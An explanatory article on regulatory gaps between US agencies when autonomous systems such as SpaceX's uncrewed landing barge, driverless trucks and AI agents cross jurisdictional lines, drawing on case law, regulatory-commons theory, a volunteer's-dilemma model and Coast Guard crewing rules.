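# Regulatory Gaps Between Agencies When Autonomous Systems Cross Domains

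## What counts as a regulatory gap between agencies?

A regulatory gap is a known hazard that no regulator has both the power and the duty to control, or that none controls in practice. Gaps between agencies tend to appear when one machine does something that lawmakers had split between several offices. In October 2014, for example, the rocket company SpaceX brought the U.S. Coast Guard's office in Jacksonville, Florida, a plan to land a used rocket on a barge at sea. Montemerlo, then head of that office's inspections division, recalled in his column *SPACEX* that it was at first "unclear" which rules applied to a vessel that could have no one aboard while under way. Freight barges of that type normally go uninspected. The company and the Coast Guard agreed on a set of design standards, and the barge became a certified oceanographic research vessel.

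As with rockets, who must act when another autonomous system goes wrong depends on how legislators divided responsibility among regulators, often long before the system existed. A delivery drone flies over a town, but a federal agency regulates the airspace. A driverless truck crosses several states in a day. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and takes actions through other software with limited human direction, may move money and arrange medical care within a single task.

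### How Congress divides the work

A US federal agency has only the powers Congress grants it by statute, and its officials cannot lawfully act beyond them, even when the danger is obvious. An agency's jurisdiction is the set of subjects, places and persons over which it has legal power. Lawmakers usually define it by place or by type of object, actor or harm.

One accident involved all of these. In June 1997, an explosion on Rig 52, a barge drilling for oil and gas in Louisiana's waters, killed four of the crew and injured two, leading to the U.S. Supreme Court case *Chao v. Mallard Bay Drilling, Inc* (2002). The Coast Guard investigated because the rig was a vessel on navigable waters. But Rig 52 was not one of the 14 types of vessel that Congress had made subject to inspection, and the investigators kept to what they called "purely vessel issues", noting that the service did not regulate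 drilling in state waters and lacked the expertise to analyse a failed well. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates employers and is concerned with harm to workers, then used the Coast Guard's findings to cite the company for failing to evacuate promptly, plan for emergencies and train its staff.

The company did not deny the charges. It argued that OSHA had no authority aboard a vessel because only the Coast Guard could regulate safety there, and a federal appeals court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. OSHA's statute excludes it only from working conditions over which other agencies "exercise" their authority, and the justices held that "mere possession" of unused authority was not enough to displace OSHA. Under the appeals court's reading, the only agency with power over emergency planning on Rig 52 would have been the Coast Guard, which had written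 no rule about it.

Under a 1983 agreement, OSHA does not enforce the Occupational Safety and Health Act for seamen on *inspected* vessels, even for conditions that no specific Coast Guard regulation addresses, because the Coast Guard has claimed authority over that whole class. An official's decision about a vessel's class therefore also determines whether OSHA may act where the Coast Guard has no rule.

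### The agencies, the states and the towns

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. It also licenses private rocket launches, reentries and spaceports, as Stratton (2018) explained from the Coast Guard's perspective in *Florida's Future in Space Travel*.

The Coast Guard regulates vessels and ports, and by statute it also covers all matters of safety at sea that Congress has not assigned to another department. Its authority extends to the exclusive economic zone (EEZ), the sea out to 200 nautical miles from the coast, where a state has some powers but ships of other states may sail freely. However, it does not have full control there. Congress gave it only a trial power to keep ships away from rocket landings more than 12 nautical miles out. According to Conner (2023), in *A Changing California Gold Coast*, nobody had yet used that power for a space mission.

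On the roads, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets design standards for vehicles, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates trucking companies and their drivers. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the same split in Congress, where separate House committees oversee the two subjects. A driverless truck fits this division poorly because the system that drives it is part of the vehicle's design.

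Unlike these agencies, states do not need a grant of power from Congress. They have a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare, which lawyers call the police power. Towns get their powers from their states. In principle, a state can therefore deal with a hazard that every federal agency has missed.

Preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state or local law on the same matter, limits that backstop. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes its forms. Preemption is express when a statute or regulation states it. Otherwise, courts may infer it when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for the states, as with nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. They may also infer it when state law conflicts with federal law, either because nobody can comply with both or because the state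 law obstructs Congress's purpose. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police power, but the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently and declined to apply it to state rules on maritime commerce, where the federal presence is old and strong.

Preemption can therefore help produce a gap when it bars states from regulating a subject on which the federal agency has done little. Private lawsuits under state law sometimes fill the gap. The legal scholar Thomas McGarity, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, argued that agencies can never foresee every harmful practice and that the common law covers some of what they miss. But preemption may also bar those lawsuits, as it did certain automobile safety claims in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000).

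A waiver or exemption is an agency's permission for named parties not to follow a rule, for a limited time or purpose. Makers of autonomous machines ask for waivers because many rules were written on the assumption that a person is on board. A waiver does not open a gap by itself, since the agency keeps its power and can attach conditions. But the hazard behind the rule remains, and it goes unaddressed if the conditions do not cover it.

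The truck bill that Peters and colleagues described would adjust both preemption and exemptions. The House transportation committee approved it 62 to 2 in May 2026. The full House had not voted when they wrote, although their title suggests it had. The bill would apply the existing preemption of state truck-safety law to driverless trucks. It would let the trucks' sensors extend past the legal width limit but forbid the Department of Transportation to exempt the trucks from inspection rules or from the rules on attending a truck.

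### What a gap is not

Auditors have settled terms for cases where too many agencies are at work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, defined three of them in *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015). Fragmentation means that more than one agency works in the same broad area and that service could improve. Overlap means that several agencies have similar goals, activities or beneficiaries, and duplication means that they do the same thing for the same people. In its first four annual reports on these problems, GAO found 188 areas in which agencies or Congress could reduce them, save money or raise revenue. But all three terms describe agencies that are already involved, so a reviewer who compares existing programs is unlikely to find a hazard that no program covers.

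For regulators, overlap has a narrower sense: two or more of them hold power over the same activity. Camacho and Glicksman (2021), in *Designing Regulation Across Organizations*, made this more exact. They separated authority over a subject, such as food or immigration, from authority over a function, and listed nine functions:

- funding
- research and monitoring
- compiling and distributing information
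- analysing information
- planning
- setting standards
- carrying out plans and issuing permits
- inspection
- enforcement

On their account, two bodies overlap only where they share both the subject and the function, so observers who look at subjects alone will miscount overlaps. Suppose two agencies both have power over driverless trucks, but one can only collect crash reports and the other can only inspect brakes. They seem to overlap because they share a subject, but there is a gap in function because neither can set a standard for the software.

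A gap differs from a conflict, where two regulators have each made a rule and an operator cannot obey both. It also differs from a weak rule, where a regulator has considered the hazard and chosen a control that critics think is too lax. Calling a weak rule a gap hides the fact that the regulator made a decision and can be held accountable for it.

A rule that nobody enforces is hard to classify. If inspectors come too seldom, the agency is doing its job badly but there is no gap, whereas if they never come, the hazard has no control in practice and counts as a gap. The difference is one of degree, so people can reasonably disagree about particular cases. The remedy also differs from that for a missing rule, because a new statute does little for an agency that already has the power and duty to act and lacks only staff.

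### A five-part test

The following five questions are a sorting device for this subject. They come from no statute, court or agency manual.

1. Is there a hazard, that is, a specific way in which the system could do harm, and does somebody know of it?
2. May any regulator act on it?
3. Must any regulator act on it?
4. Does that regulator have the information it would need?
5. Does it in fact act?

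Whether an agency has the power to act and whether it has acted are separate questions because of cases like Rig 52, where the Coast Guard had the authority but had not used it. Power and duty also need separate questions because Congress can grant one without the other. *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control*, which describes how legislators steer agencies, treats "powers, duties, and functions" as separate items that a statute may list.

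A hazard may still go uncontrolled when each question gets a "yes" from a different agency, with one holding the power, another the duty to investigate and a third the data. It passes the test only if a single regulator answers yes to every question, or if several together do so and have a working handoff between them. A handoff is the point at which responsibility for a system passes from one regulator to another. OSHA's citations over Rig 52 rested largely on information from the Coast Guard, so information did pass between the agencies, but only after four people had died.

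The simplest kind of gap is *no power*, where no agency may act and usually only a legislature can fix the problem. *Power without duty* is harder to spot because some agency has the legal authority to act. The Coast Guard's position on drilling barges came close to this. Its general authority covered them, but Congress required inspection only for the 14 listed types, and the service had no rules on drilling emergencies aboard the rest. An agency sometimes controls a hazard without any duty to do so. This makes people safer, but the agency can stop whenever its budget or leadership changes, so there is still a gap under the definition.

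Sometimes officials cannot answer the questions about power and duty until they have decided what the object is. The rocket barge was a mild example of this gap, *an object that fits no category*. In a presentation on vessel classes, the U.S. Coast Guard describes an oceanic research vessel as one "employed only" in teaching or research on oceans and lakes, and not in commercial service. Catching rockets for a company is a poor match for that description, and Montemerlo did not explain why the barge was classed that way. The classification did bring the barge under inspection.

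In *a failed handoff*, two regulators each have a share of the work, but they miss the hazard where their responsibilities meet. In June 2015 a SpaceX rocket broke up shortly after launch and scattered debris as far as 150 miles offshore, turning a flight problem into a problem for ships. Stratton wrote that the accident "exposed gaps in coordination" among the Coast Guard, other agencies and the launch companies. During the space shuttle years, the Coast Guard and other maritime partners together used more than 84 people for the four days before a launch. By June 2015 the Coast Guard's own support was down to six. The last kind of gap is *missing information*, where a regulator has the power and the duty to act but cannot see the hazard because the reports go to a different office or never leave the company.

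Some gaps are also unowned risks, meaning that nobody can name the body that must act. But when the gap is missing information, everyone may know whose job it is to act.

To illustrate the test, suppose a country has two transport regulators, a Harbour Board for anything afloat and a Road Office for anything on a public road. A company builds an uncrewed delivery vehicle that floats across a bay, climbs a ramp on the company's own land and drives into town.

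A battery fire while the craft is in the bay is a real and known hazard. The Harbour Board's statute gives it power over every craft afloat and requires it to inspect each one every year. Operators must report fires to the Board, and its inspectors do open the battery compartment. The answer to each question is yes, so this hazard does not fall into a regulatory gap. The battery rules might still be poor, but complaints about them clearly go to the Board.

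As the vehicle drives up the ramp out of the water, its software switches from satellite steering to cameras. For two seconds it steers by neither, close to the people who unload it. The Harbour Board's power ends at the waterline and the Road Office's begins at the public road. Nobody may act on the ramp, so the hazard fails at the second question.

Small changes to the law would replace this failure with another. If the legislature says that the Road Office "may" regulate private ramps, the office has the power to act but no duty to do so. If it writes "must", but only for "motor vehicles" in a statute that excludes anything with a hull, officials have to argue about whether the vehicle qualifies. If the legislature drops that exclusion, the Road Office has a clear duty, but it cannot see the two seconds if the vehicle's steering logs still go only to the Harbour Board. And if both regulators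 get the logs and have power over the ramp, each may assume that the other has checked the switch.

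## Why can several regulators leave a risk that none of them handles?

Two regulators with power over the same hazard may not keep people safer than one would. The legal scholar William Buzbee explained why in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), whose title alludes to the tragedy of the commons. In that tragedy, herders overgraze a shared pasture because each keeps the gain from an extra animal while everyone shares the damage. Regulators share the opportunity to regulate, and they use it too little because whoever acts bears the burden while everybody benefits.

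### The regulatory commons

Buzbee's argument starts with problems that many regulators could address, such as urban sprawl. County zoning boards, state highway departments, and federal and state environmental agencies all have some influence over sprawl, but none of them is responsible for controlling it.

He also describes a mismatch between those jurisdictions and the area the harm affects. A county that limits building loses tax revenue, while much of the benefit goes to its neighbours. Suppose a harm costs 100, spread evenly over four jurisdictions, and any one of them could prevent it for 30. A regulator responsible for the whole area would spend 30 to save 100. Each of the four considers only its own loss of 25, so none of them spends the 30.

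The third premise is that officials get little credit for acting first. They have to study a problem outside their routine, face firms that oppose them and perhaps defend an untested power in court. If they succeed in preventing an accident, few voters notice. Their staff and budget are already committed to programs that a statute requires.

An official who is solely responsible for a job will have to answer for an accident, but when six offices could have acted, each can blame the other five. Legislators have a similar incentive, according to Freeman and Rossi (2012) in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*. When several agencies share a responsibility, members of Congress can claim credit for popular decisions and blame the agencies they do not oversee, so some of the people who could end the confusion benefit from it. Shared responsibility also helps firms that want to be left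 alone, since they only need every office to do nothing, while citizens who want protection must work out which office to petition.

The theory needs its premises in combination, because several regulators who all expected praise for acting would compete to act first. It also assumes that someone has the power to act, so in the terms of the five-part test it explains *power without duty* better than *no power*.

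Legal scholar Jacob Gersen examined both overlaps and gaps in agencies' authority in *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006). Congress may give a subject to one agency or to several, and it may assign the whole subject or leave part of it to nobody. Gersen called the unassigned part underlap. The two choices are independent, so three agencies can share authority over one part of a subject while none has authority over another. Whether any agency then covers the unassigned part depends partly on whether its officials want the work, because they can read the same statute broadly to claim it or narrowly to avoid it.

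Jason Marisam's *Duplicative Delegations* found that statutes often give the same authority to different agencies, and that the duplication is usually unintentional or incidental to some other aim. Serious conflict is less common than the statutes would suggest because Congress and the White House press agencies to stay out of each other's way. That pressure saves money, but it may also widen gaps, because auditors will criticize an agency for repeating another's work, while an agency that leaves a shared hazard alone can say it was avoiding duplication. Freeman and Rossi report that Marisam considered abdication the most common result of duplicated authority.

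### Accidents where two controllers meet

Engineers who study accidents found a similar pattern inside factories and air forces, where winning votes was not a motive. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats an accident as a failure of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* she asks which person, program or organisation should have kept a system within safe limits, and why it did not. She still argues for this approach in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), and notes that most of her field's tools are 50 to 70 years old.

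Leveson takes one of her categories from the French psychologist Jacques Leplat, who suggested that accidents are most likely in boundary areas, where two controllers run separate processes that touch, and overlap areas, where two controllers run the same process. Leplat described an iron and steel plant with frequent accidents where the blast furnace department met the transport department. A signal showing transport workers the furnace's state broke and stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to fix it.

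He also cited a steel industry study in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where two groups worked together, although those areas made up a small percentage of the total. This suggests that divided control may contribute to incidents, but shared areas may also be where the heaviest equipment moves, so the figure does not isolate the effect of divided control.

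Other cases show more directly how people can assume that someone else is handling a risk. After a launch failure led to the loss of a US Milstar military satellite, investigators learned that nobody had tested the rocket's software with the data tape loaded for the flight. Each group involved in testing had assumed that another group was doing it. In 1994, American fighter pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. A surveillance officer thought she had to track aircraft only south of the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area to the north thought she was tracking his aircraft too.

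Overlap can also fail when both controllers act. Before two aircraft collided over southern Germany in 2002, the onboard collision-avoidance system and the air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. One crew followed the system and the other followed the controller. If both crews had followed the same source, the aircraft would have missed each other.

Leveson also reports an idea from the researcher Faverge that carries over to government. Two groups of workers find it harder to communicate, and the risk grows, as more levels of management separate them from a common manager. The two American road safety agencies, NHTSA and FMCSA, both answer to the Secretary of Transportation. The FAA and the Coast Guard are in different departments, so the nearest person with authority over both is the president. A federal agency and a state have no common manager at all. If Faverge was right,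 the boundary between a federal agency and a state should be among the hardest to manage, though his evidence came from workplaces and nobody in these sources tested his idea on regulators.

### A small model of waiting

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced a simple game-theory model of this kind of waiting, the volunteer's dilemma. The example below uses invented numbers, not measurements of any real agency.

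There are *n* regulators, and any one of them could control a hazard alone. If at least one acts, every regulator gains *b*, because the accident does not happen on its watch. A regulator that acts loses *c* in staff time, litigation and political trouble, and *c* is smaller than *b*. They all decide at the same time without communicating.

A sole regulator gains *b* − *c* by acting and nothing by waiting, so it acts. With two or more, each does better to wait if another is sure to act, and to act if all the others are sure to wait. The usual approach to such a game is to look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which every regulator acts with the same probability and none could do better by changing its own. Let *q* be the probability that any one regulator waits.

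1. A regulator that acts gets *b* − *c*, whatever the others do.
2. A regulator that waits gets *b* unless all of the other *n* − 1 regulators wait too, which happens with probability *q*^(*n*−1). Its expected gain is therefore *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)).
3. In equilibrium these two amounts are equal, since otherwise every regulator would switch to the better choice. Setting them equal gives *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*, so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).
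4. The hazard goes uncontrolled when all *n* regulators wait. The probability of that is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

If acting costs 30% of what each regulator gains from a controlled hazard, the results are these:

| Number of regulators | Chance that any one of them acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 9% |
| 4 | 33% | 20% |
| 10 | 13% | 26% |

Adding a regulator makes the others less likely to act, and this outweighs the new regulator's own chance of acting. As the number of regulators grows, the chance that nobody acts rises toward the ratio of cost to benefit, which is 30% here. That ratio has a larger effect than the number of regulators. With four regulators, raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 increases the chance that nobody acts from 20% to 74%. Once the cost *c* exceeds the benefit *b*, nobody acts, however few regulators there are. That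 is why the four jurisdictions, which each counted 25 of the harm against a cost of 30, did not act.

The model leaves out several features of real regulation. Officials talk to each other and can watch for a while before deciding, so the result may be a late response rather than a permanent gap. Regulators also differ in what they stand to lose, some do not know about the hazard, and often none can control it alone.

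Besides the symmetric equilibrium, there is another in which one regulator always acts and the rest always wait, since none of them has a reason to change. A statute that names a lead agency, the one that runs a process involving several agencies, could move regulators to that outcome without removing anyone's power. On this account, the problem comes less from the number of regulators than from the lack of any way to tell which one should act.

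The model's most serious omission is the benefit an agency can gain by acting. Suppose an agency that acts gains *d* in budget, staff or standing. Its net cost is then *c* − *d*, and if *d* is larger than *c*, every regulator acts whatever the others do, so the hazard has too many regulators. Whether a risk goes unhandled therefore depends heavily on whether agencies want the work.

### Agencies that want the work

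Regulators often compete for jurisdiction. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* uses the example of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which went to federal court against each other over which of them had jurisdiction. Congress also contributes to the overlap. On one view that Freeman and Rossi set out, whenever a new power is available, each committee tries to get a share for the agencies it oversees.

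Career incentives may have the same effect. The economists Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova measured how many agencies oversee each subject, using the full text of the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of rules and notices. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, they report that individual regulators are more likely to be promoted when their agency moves outside its core expertise. The resulting overlap raises firms' costs and slows their growth. Inconsistent rules cost firms the most, but duplicate rules are expensive too.

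This is good evidence against the claim that shared jurisdiction generally leads to neglect. It is weaker evidence about gaps, because the Federal Register contains what agencies published. Researchers can find five agencies writing about the same subject there, but they will have trouble finding a hazard that nobody wrote about. Agencies also choose where to compete, and the same agency may compete hard for a market with large firms and large fines but avoid a rare accident on a boundary between jurisdictions.

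Competition between regulators does not always produce better regulation. Li's *An Economic Analysis of Regulatory Overlap and Regulatory Competition* (2015) studied how Chinese agencies review foreign investment. Li found that each agency added another approval for investors to obtain, rather than checking its rivals as the theory predicted, and that the costs outweighed the benefits.

Li's investors needed every agency's consent, and much depends on that condition. Parisi, Schulz and Klick, in *Two Dimensions of Regulatory Competition*, separate cases where every regulator must act from cases where one is enough. They build on an example of a parking lot with two owners, each of whom sells a permit that every driver needs. Let demand fall from 1 towards 0 as the total price rises. If each owner sets a price to maximise its own income, each charges 1/3, for a total of 2/3. A single owner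 would charge 1/2, so the two owners together turn away drivers whom one owner would have admitted. Where one regulator's action is enough, their theorems give the opposite result, and independent regulators use their power less than they would if they decided jointly. (Their verbal summary swaps the two cases, but the parking example agrees with the theorems.)

When regulators delay, the effect on safety depends on whether the machine can operate in the meantime. If it needs approval from both regulators first, inaction by either one keeps it out of use, so the public waits longer for its benefits but is not exposed to its hazards. If it may operate until a regulator restricts it, the public is exposed to those hazards while neither regulator acts.

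The Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading on their own account, shows how a restriction can stall when it needs joint action. Congress passed it in 2010 and told five agencies to write the details. Weaver (2014) quotes a news report that it "languishes unfinished and unenforced" among them. The agencies finished in December 2013. This was not a volunteer's dilemma, because all five had a duty to act, but the practical effect was much the same for more than three years.

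### When a second regulator catches what the first one missed

The argument for overlapping regulators comes partly from engineering, where designers add a spare part so that a machine keeps working if the first one fails. Li traces how scholars of government applied this idea to agencies. Freeman and Rossi give a hypothetical example in which the federal office for offshore energy fails to enforce its drilling standards, but a Coast Guard inspector finds that a rig falls short of international ones. The second agency would provide another chance to prevent a disaster.

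How much a second inspector helps depends on whether inspectors become less careful when someone else is also checking. In an invented example where each inspector independently misses 10% of defects, the two together miss only 1%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and misses 40%, together they miss 16%, which is more than one careful inspector would miss alone. With these numbers, two inspectors do better than one careful inspector only if each still catches more than about 68% of defects. Two agencies that rely on the same company's test data are not independent, and may make the same mistake.

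*Regulatory Overlap, Overlapping Legal Fields, and Statutory Discontinuities* (2011), by the legal scholar Todd Aagaard, offers the best evidence in these sources that overlap can work in practice. Aagaard examined six cases in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and OSHA, the workplace safety agency, both had jurisdiction, and concluded that they had managed the overlap so that it improved regulation. He argued that some problems cut across legal fields and suit more than one agency. For example, a chemical that escapes from a tank can harm both a worker and a neighbour. Overlap also helps agencies deal with discontinuities between statutes that Congress wrote separately.

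OSHA's standards do not apply to state and local government employees unless their state runs an OSHA-approved plan that covers them. For asbestos, the EPA closed this gap by using its power over toxic substances to extend OSHA's standards to the employees left out. It could do so because its own jurisdiction happened to cover the gap.

The same two agencies, the EPA and OSHA, protected farmworkers less well. In 1989 both were proposing to expand their rules on pesticide exposure. Burton (1989) considered the EPA's existing rules inadequate, but thought that their existence might bar OSHA from issuing better ones. Under the clause that the Supreme Court later interpreted in the Rig 52 case, OSHA gives way once another agency has acted on the same working conditions. The Court's ruling does little for workers where that agency's rule is weak. The clause prevents employers from facing two sets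 of rules, but it also removes a second set that might have protected workers where the first did not.

The EPA and OSHA have different workplace limits for methylene chloride, an industrial solvent, and there is a current dispute over which should prevail. The EPA's limit is 2 parts per million and OSHA's is 25. In setting them, the EPA had to judge whether the risk was unreasonable without considering cost, whereas OSHA had to prove that its controls were economically and technically feasible. The EPA itself drew this contrast in a passage quoted by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. OSHA concedes on its website that many of its exposure limits are outdated, so the EPA is acting as the backup that the theory of redundancy describes.

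Industry sees chemical regulation as inconsistent. A draft bill would forbid the EPA to issue a chemical rule that is inconsistent with another agency's requirement for the same substance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Debate Swirls Over Agency Oversight of Workplace Chemical Safety* (2026). Randy Rabinowitz, who directs the OSH Law Project, replied that there is no inconsistency, because a company that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one. Her argument is right for two numerical limits on the same exposure, but it would not help an operator if one regulator told it to stop and another told it to keep moving.

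### Which outcome is likelier

Aagaard chose cases in which the agencies had managed their overlap well, and Leveson chose accidents, so neither set can show how often shared jurisdiction leads to neglect. Freeman and Rossi doubt that anyone can generalise about redundancy, and cite the political scientist James Q. Wilson's view that good and bad kinds are hard to tell apart. The conditions that favour neglect or good management are easier to state than the likelihood of either.

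Regulators are more likely to neglect a risk when the activity is lawful until somebody restricts it, when any one of several regulators could restrict it, and when the one that does will make enemies without gaining staff or money. Neglect is even more likely when most of the harm falls outside each regulator's jurisdiction. Hazards that are brief or arise at a handoff fit this description well because they are a small part of any regulator's job. Regulators are more likely to compete for jurisdiction when the subject brings budget and prestige, or when they fear that a rival will set the rules for firms they already supervise.

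Overlapping authority tends to protect people when both agencies already have inspectors and rules in the field, and when the second agency's statute reaches people or places the first one's does not. The EPA and OSHA had both advantages on asbestos. It also helps if neither agency's rule automatically displaces the other's. But overlap alone does not make agencies work together. In *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (2019), Camacho and Glicksman treat overlap and coordination as separate features, each of which can exist without the other. Congress can therefore give two agencies the same power and still require them to tell each other what they have checked.

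An accident can change these incentives quickly. Officials get credit for acting, and they find it harder to pass on blame because reporters and investigators ask who was responsible. If a new kind of machine has not had a serious accident, officials have neither incentive to act, and its operators can truthfully say that it has hurt nobody.

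## Who is responsible when a rocket lands on an uncrewed ship at sea?

The Coast Guard is responsible for the ship and the FAA for the rocket. That division covers most of the voyage but leaves two problems. First, Congress wrote the crewing laws for ships with people aboard, so the Coast Guard's power to approve an uncrewed one has been doubtful. Second, more than 12 nautical miles from shore, the Coast Guard asks foreign ships to keep clear of a rocket but does not order them to. Congress has addressed both problems with temporary programs.

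### How the landing barge got its certificate

SpaceX took its plan to the Coast Guard in October 2014 and attempted its first landing on 9 January 2015. The barge, MARMAC 300, measures 170 feet by 300. According to Montemerlo, a shipyard in Morgan City, Louisiana, fitted it with equipment including four steerable thrusters, which a computer uses to hold it within three metres of its intended position. SpaceX controls the barge by satellite link or Wi-Fi. Nobody is aboard to fight a fire, so operators can set off two fire-suppression systems remotely. A backup power supply can run vital systems for up to two hours.

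The Coast Guard's local officer in charge of marine inspection approves such a vessel by issuing its certificate of inspection. For a new design, that officer may reach a "design basis agreement" with the owner and consult headquarters. *Innovations In The Commercial Space Industry Is Impacting The Maritime Sector* (Pribyl, 2021), a maritime lawyer's account of these operations, concludes that for practical purposes approval "begins and ends" with this officer. For MARMAC 300, the Coast Guard's Marine Safety Center helped set the design standards. Inspectors from Jacksonville then spent several days offshore testing the positioning system and the remote safety controls, tests they do not normally have to do for vessels in their area.

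The barge's certification as an oceanographic research vessel brought this equipment under inspection. A certificate of inspection must also state the officers and crew a vessel needs to operate safely, but Montemerlo did not mention what this certificate listed for a barge that sails without a crew.

### One recovery, from port to port

The rocket's first stage, called the booster, lands on the barge. The table divides a recovery into six steps. SpaceX carries out all of them, and the last column lists the regulator.

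| Step | What happens | Responsible regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tow out | A tug takes the barge to the landing site | Coast Guard, through its local commander |
| Station-keeping | The barge holds its position with nobody aboard | Coast Guard, through the barge's certificate |
| Flight | The booster separates and flies back | FAA, through the company's licence |
| Landing | The booster touches down on the deck | FAA for the rocket, Coast Guard for the barge |
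| Securing | Technicians board the barge and fasten the rocket | Coast Guard for the vessel; less clear for the technicians |
| Return | A tug brings barge and rocket back to port | Coast Guard, with the port and the police |

The local Coast Guard commander is the Captain of the Port, who enforces the law in a designated area of water. This officer can close an area to traffic by declaring a safety zone, and anyone who enters without permission risks civil or criminal penalties. According to Pribyl, however, FAA rules do not require the Coast Guard to send boats to a commercial launch or landing, and the companies generally do not reimburse it when it does. The cost to the Coast Guard grows as landings move farther offshore.

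Once the tug lets go, the barge depends on its thrusters and data link. SpaceX staff wait nearby on an offshore supply vessel that carries their control centre. The Coast Guard remains responsible for the barge throughout, though no crew are aboard to receive an order.

The FAA licenses the flight and requires the operator to prepare a safety risk assessment. NASA buys flights from launch companies but does not regulate them. For a launch from a vessel, Pribyl said jurisdiction "essentially shifts to the FAA once the rocket leaves" the deck. He gave no equivalent rule for landings. By the same logic, the Coast Guard would take over at touchdown, but a bad landing is both a rocket failure and a ship casualty.

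On the first landing attempt, the fins that steer the falling booster ran out of hydraulic fluid, and the booster hit the deck hard. The fault was in the rocket, which the FAA regulates, but the damage was to a thruster unit and deck plating that the Coast Guard had inspected. Montemerlo reported no harm to the barge's stability. A heavier impact could have disabled the positioning system and set an empty barge adrift. The Coast Guard would then have had to deal with the consequences of a rocket design that it has no power to approve.

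After a successful landing, technicians cross from the supply vessel to secure the 155-foot rocket. Neither Montemerlo nor Pribyl addressed which agency regulates their safety. Under the 1983 agreement, OSHA leaves the working conditions of seamen on inspected vessels to the Coast Guard. MARMAC 300 is an inspected vessel, but a technician who boards it briefly to fasten landing legs may not be a seaman. If he is not, OSHA might claim the authority it used on Rig 52, but that rig was in Louisiana's waters, and a landing barge may be far outside any state's waters.

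The hazard moves with the rocket on its way back to port. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Safety Zone; Rocket Debris Control and Removal Operations*, a temporary rule on a 2018 docket, set a moving safety zone of 1,000 yards around a Falcon 9 near Port Canaveral. The port, which also handles many cruise ships, worked with the Coast Guard and with state and local police on a security plan for recovery missions, according to Seapower's *Space Mission Support*.

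### An audit of the Coast Guard's powers

In 2021 Congress asked for a study of whether the Coast Guard's legal powers would be adequate for the coming decade. The National Academies, private bodies of scientists and engineers that advise the US government, published the study in 2023 as *The Coast Guard's Next Decade*.

The study committee first listed ten developments that the Coast Guard was likely to face: autonomous systems, cybersecurity risk, commercial spaceflight, offshore wind energy, aquaculture, the Arctic, ship decarbonisation, disasters, migration and illegal fishing. It then identified more than 30 types of action the service would probably have to take in response, from writing rules to changing its operations. Finally, it compared those actions with the statutes, looking for clear cases where the service's legal authority was missing, too constrained or uncertain.

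The committee found two possible gaps in the Coast Guard's authority. Crewing requirements may stop the Coast Guard from approving ships that use autonomous systems in place of a crew, and limits on its power over foreign ships in the exclusive economic zone (EEZ) may keep it from protecting both those ships and the spaceflights. The committee judged that the Coast Guard generally had enough authority for everything else on the list.

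The review was high-level and drew on consultations with Coast Guard leaders, outside maritime specialists and technical experts, and on the committee's own judgement, so it may have missed smaller defects. It also covered only one agency's statutes. In terms of the five-part test, it addresses whether the Coast Guard *may* act. Because it looked for missing powers, it was unlikely to settle whether the Coast Guard must act or whether it gets the information it needs from the FAA.

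### Crewing laws and the recovery pilot

Von Ah (2025), in *Coast Guard*, explained the crewing rules to a House subcommittee on behalf of GAO. Under the main statute, the number of officers certain vessels must carry generally depends on their tonnage, and every vessel must have a credentialed master. Coast Guard regulations allow automated systems to replace some crew once the owner has shown the systems are safe and reliable, but the crew can never fall below the statutory minimum. Officials told GAO they could consider approving software that navigates a ship by itself, provided the ship still met that minimum.

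An owner who accepts those terms pays for both the software and the crew. Officials thought this cost and companies' reluctance to share their designs were two reasons why companies brought them so few autonomous ships to evaluate. Yet the National Academies wanted more evidence of how such ships perform before Congress settled the question. The crewing law therefore limits the evidence Congress would need to change it.

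This is not a regulatory gap as defined earlier, because the Coast Guard can control the hazard of an uncrewed ship in busy water by refusing permission. However, it lacked a clear power to grant permission, and the crewing laws would keep uncrewed ships in port if strictly applied.

SpaceX was using uncrewed barges almost eight years before Congress addressed them. Pribyl explained that the Coast Guard fits novel vessels into existing law through exceptions, exclusions and exemptions, supported by informal policy. The public had some protection because inspectors had tested the barge MARMAC 300. But the conditions placed on it came from a local agreement, and the officer at another port might have asked for different ones.

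In December 2022 Congress gave the practice a firmer basis in section 11504 of that year's defence authorisation act. AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 11504 ("At-sea recovery operations pilot program")* (2022) reproduces the text. The section created a pilot program, meaning a trial with an end date, for uncrewed vessels that recover rockets. It covers three activities:

- monitoring a recovery from over the horizon while a rocket part comes down on an uncrewed vessel
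- operating and monitoring such a vessel when no other vessel or person accompanies it
- moving or testing uncrewed vessels without a tow line, except within 12 nautical miles of a port

For these activities, the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes the Coast Guard, may waive or modify "regulations and guidance". The Secretary has less power over statutes, but may allow operations that are consistent "to the extent practicable" with the navigation and crewing laws. A barge with no crew cannot comply with much of a crewing law, so the permission depends heavily on that phrase. Von Ah described this as authority to waive certain crew requirements, and Coast Guard officials told GAO that they have no such authority for any other autonomous vessel.

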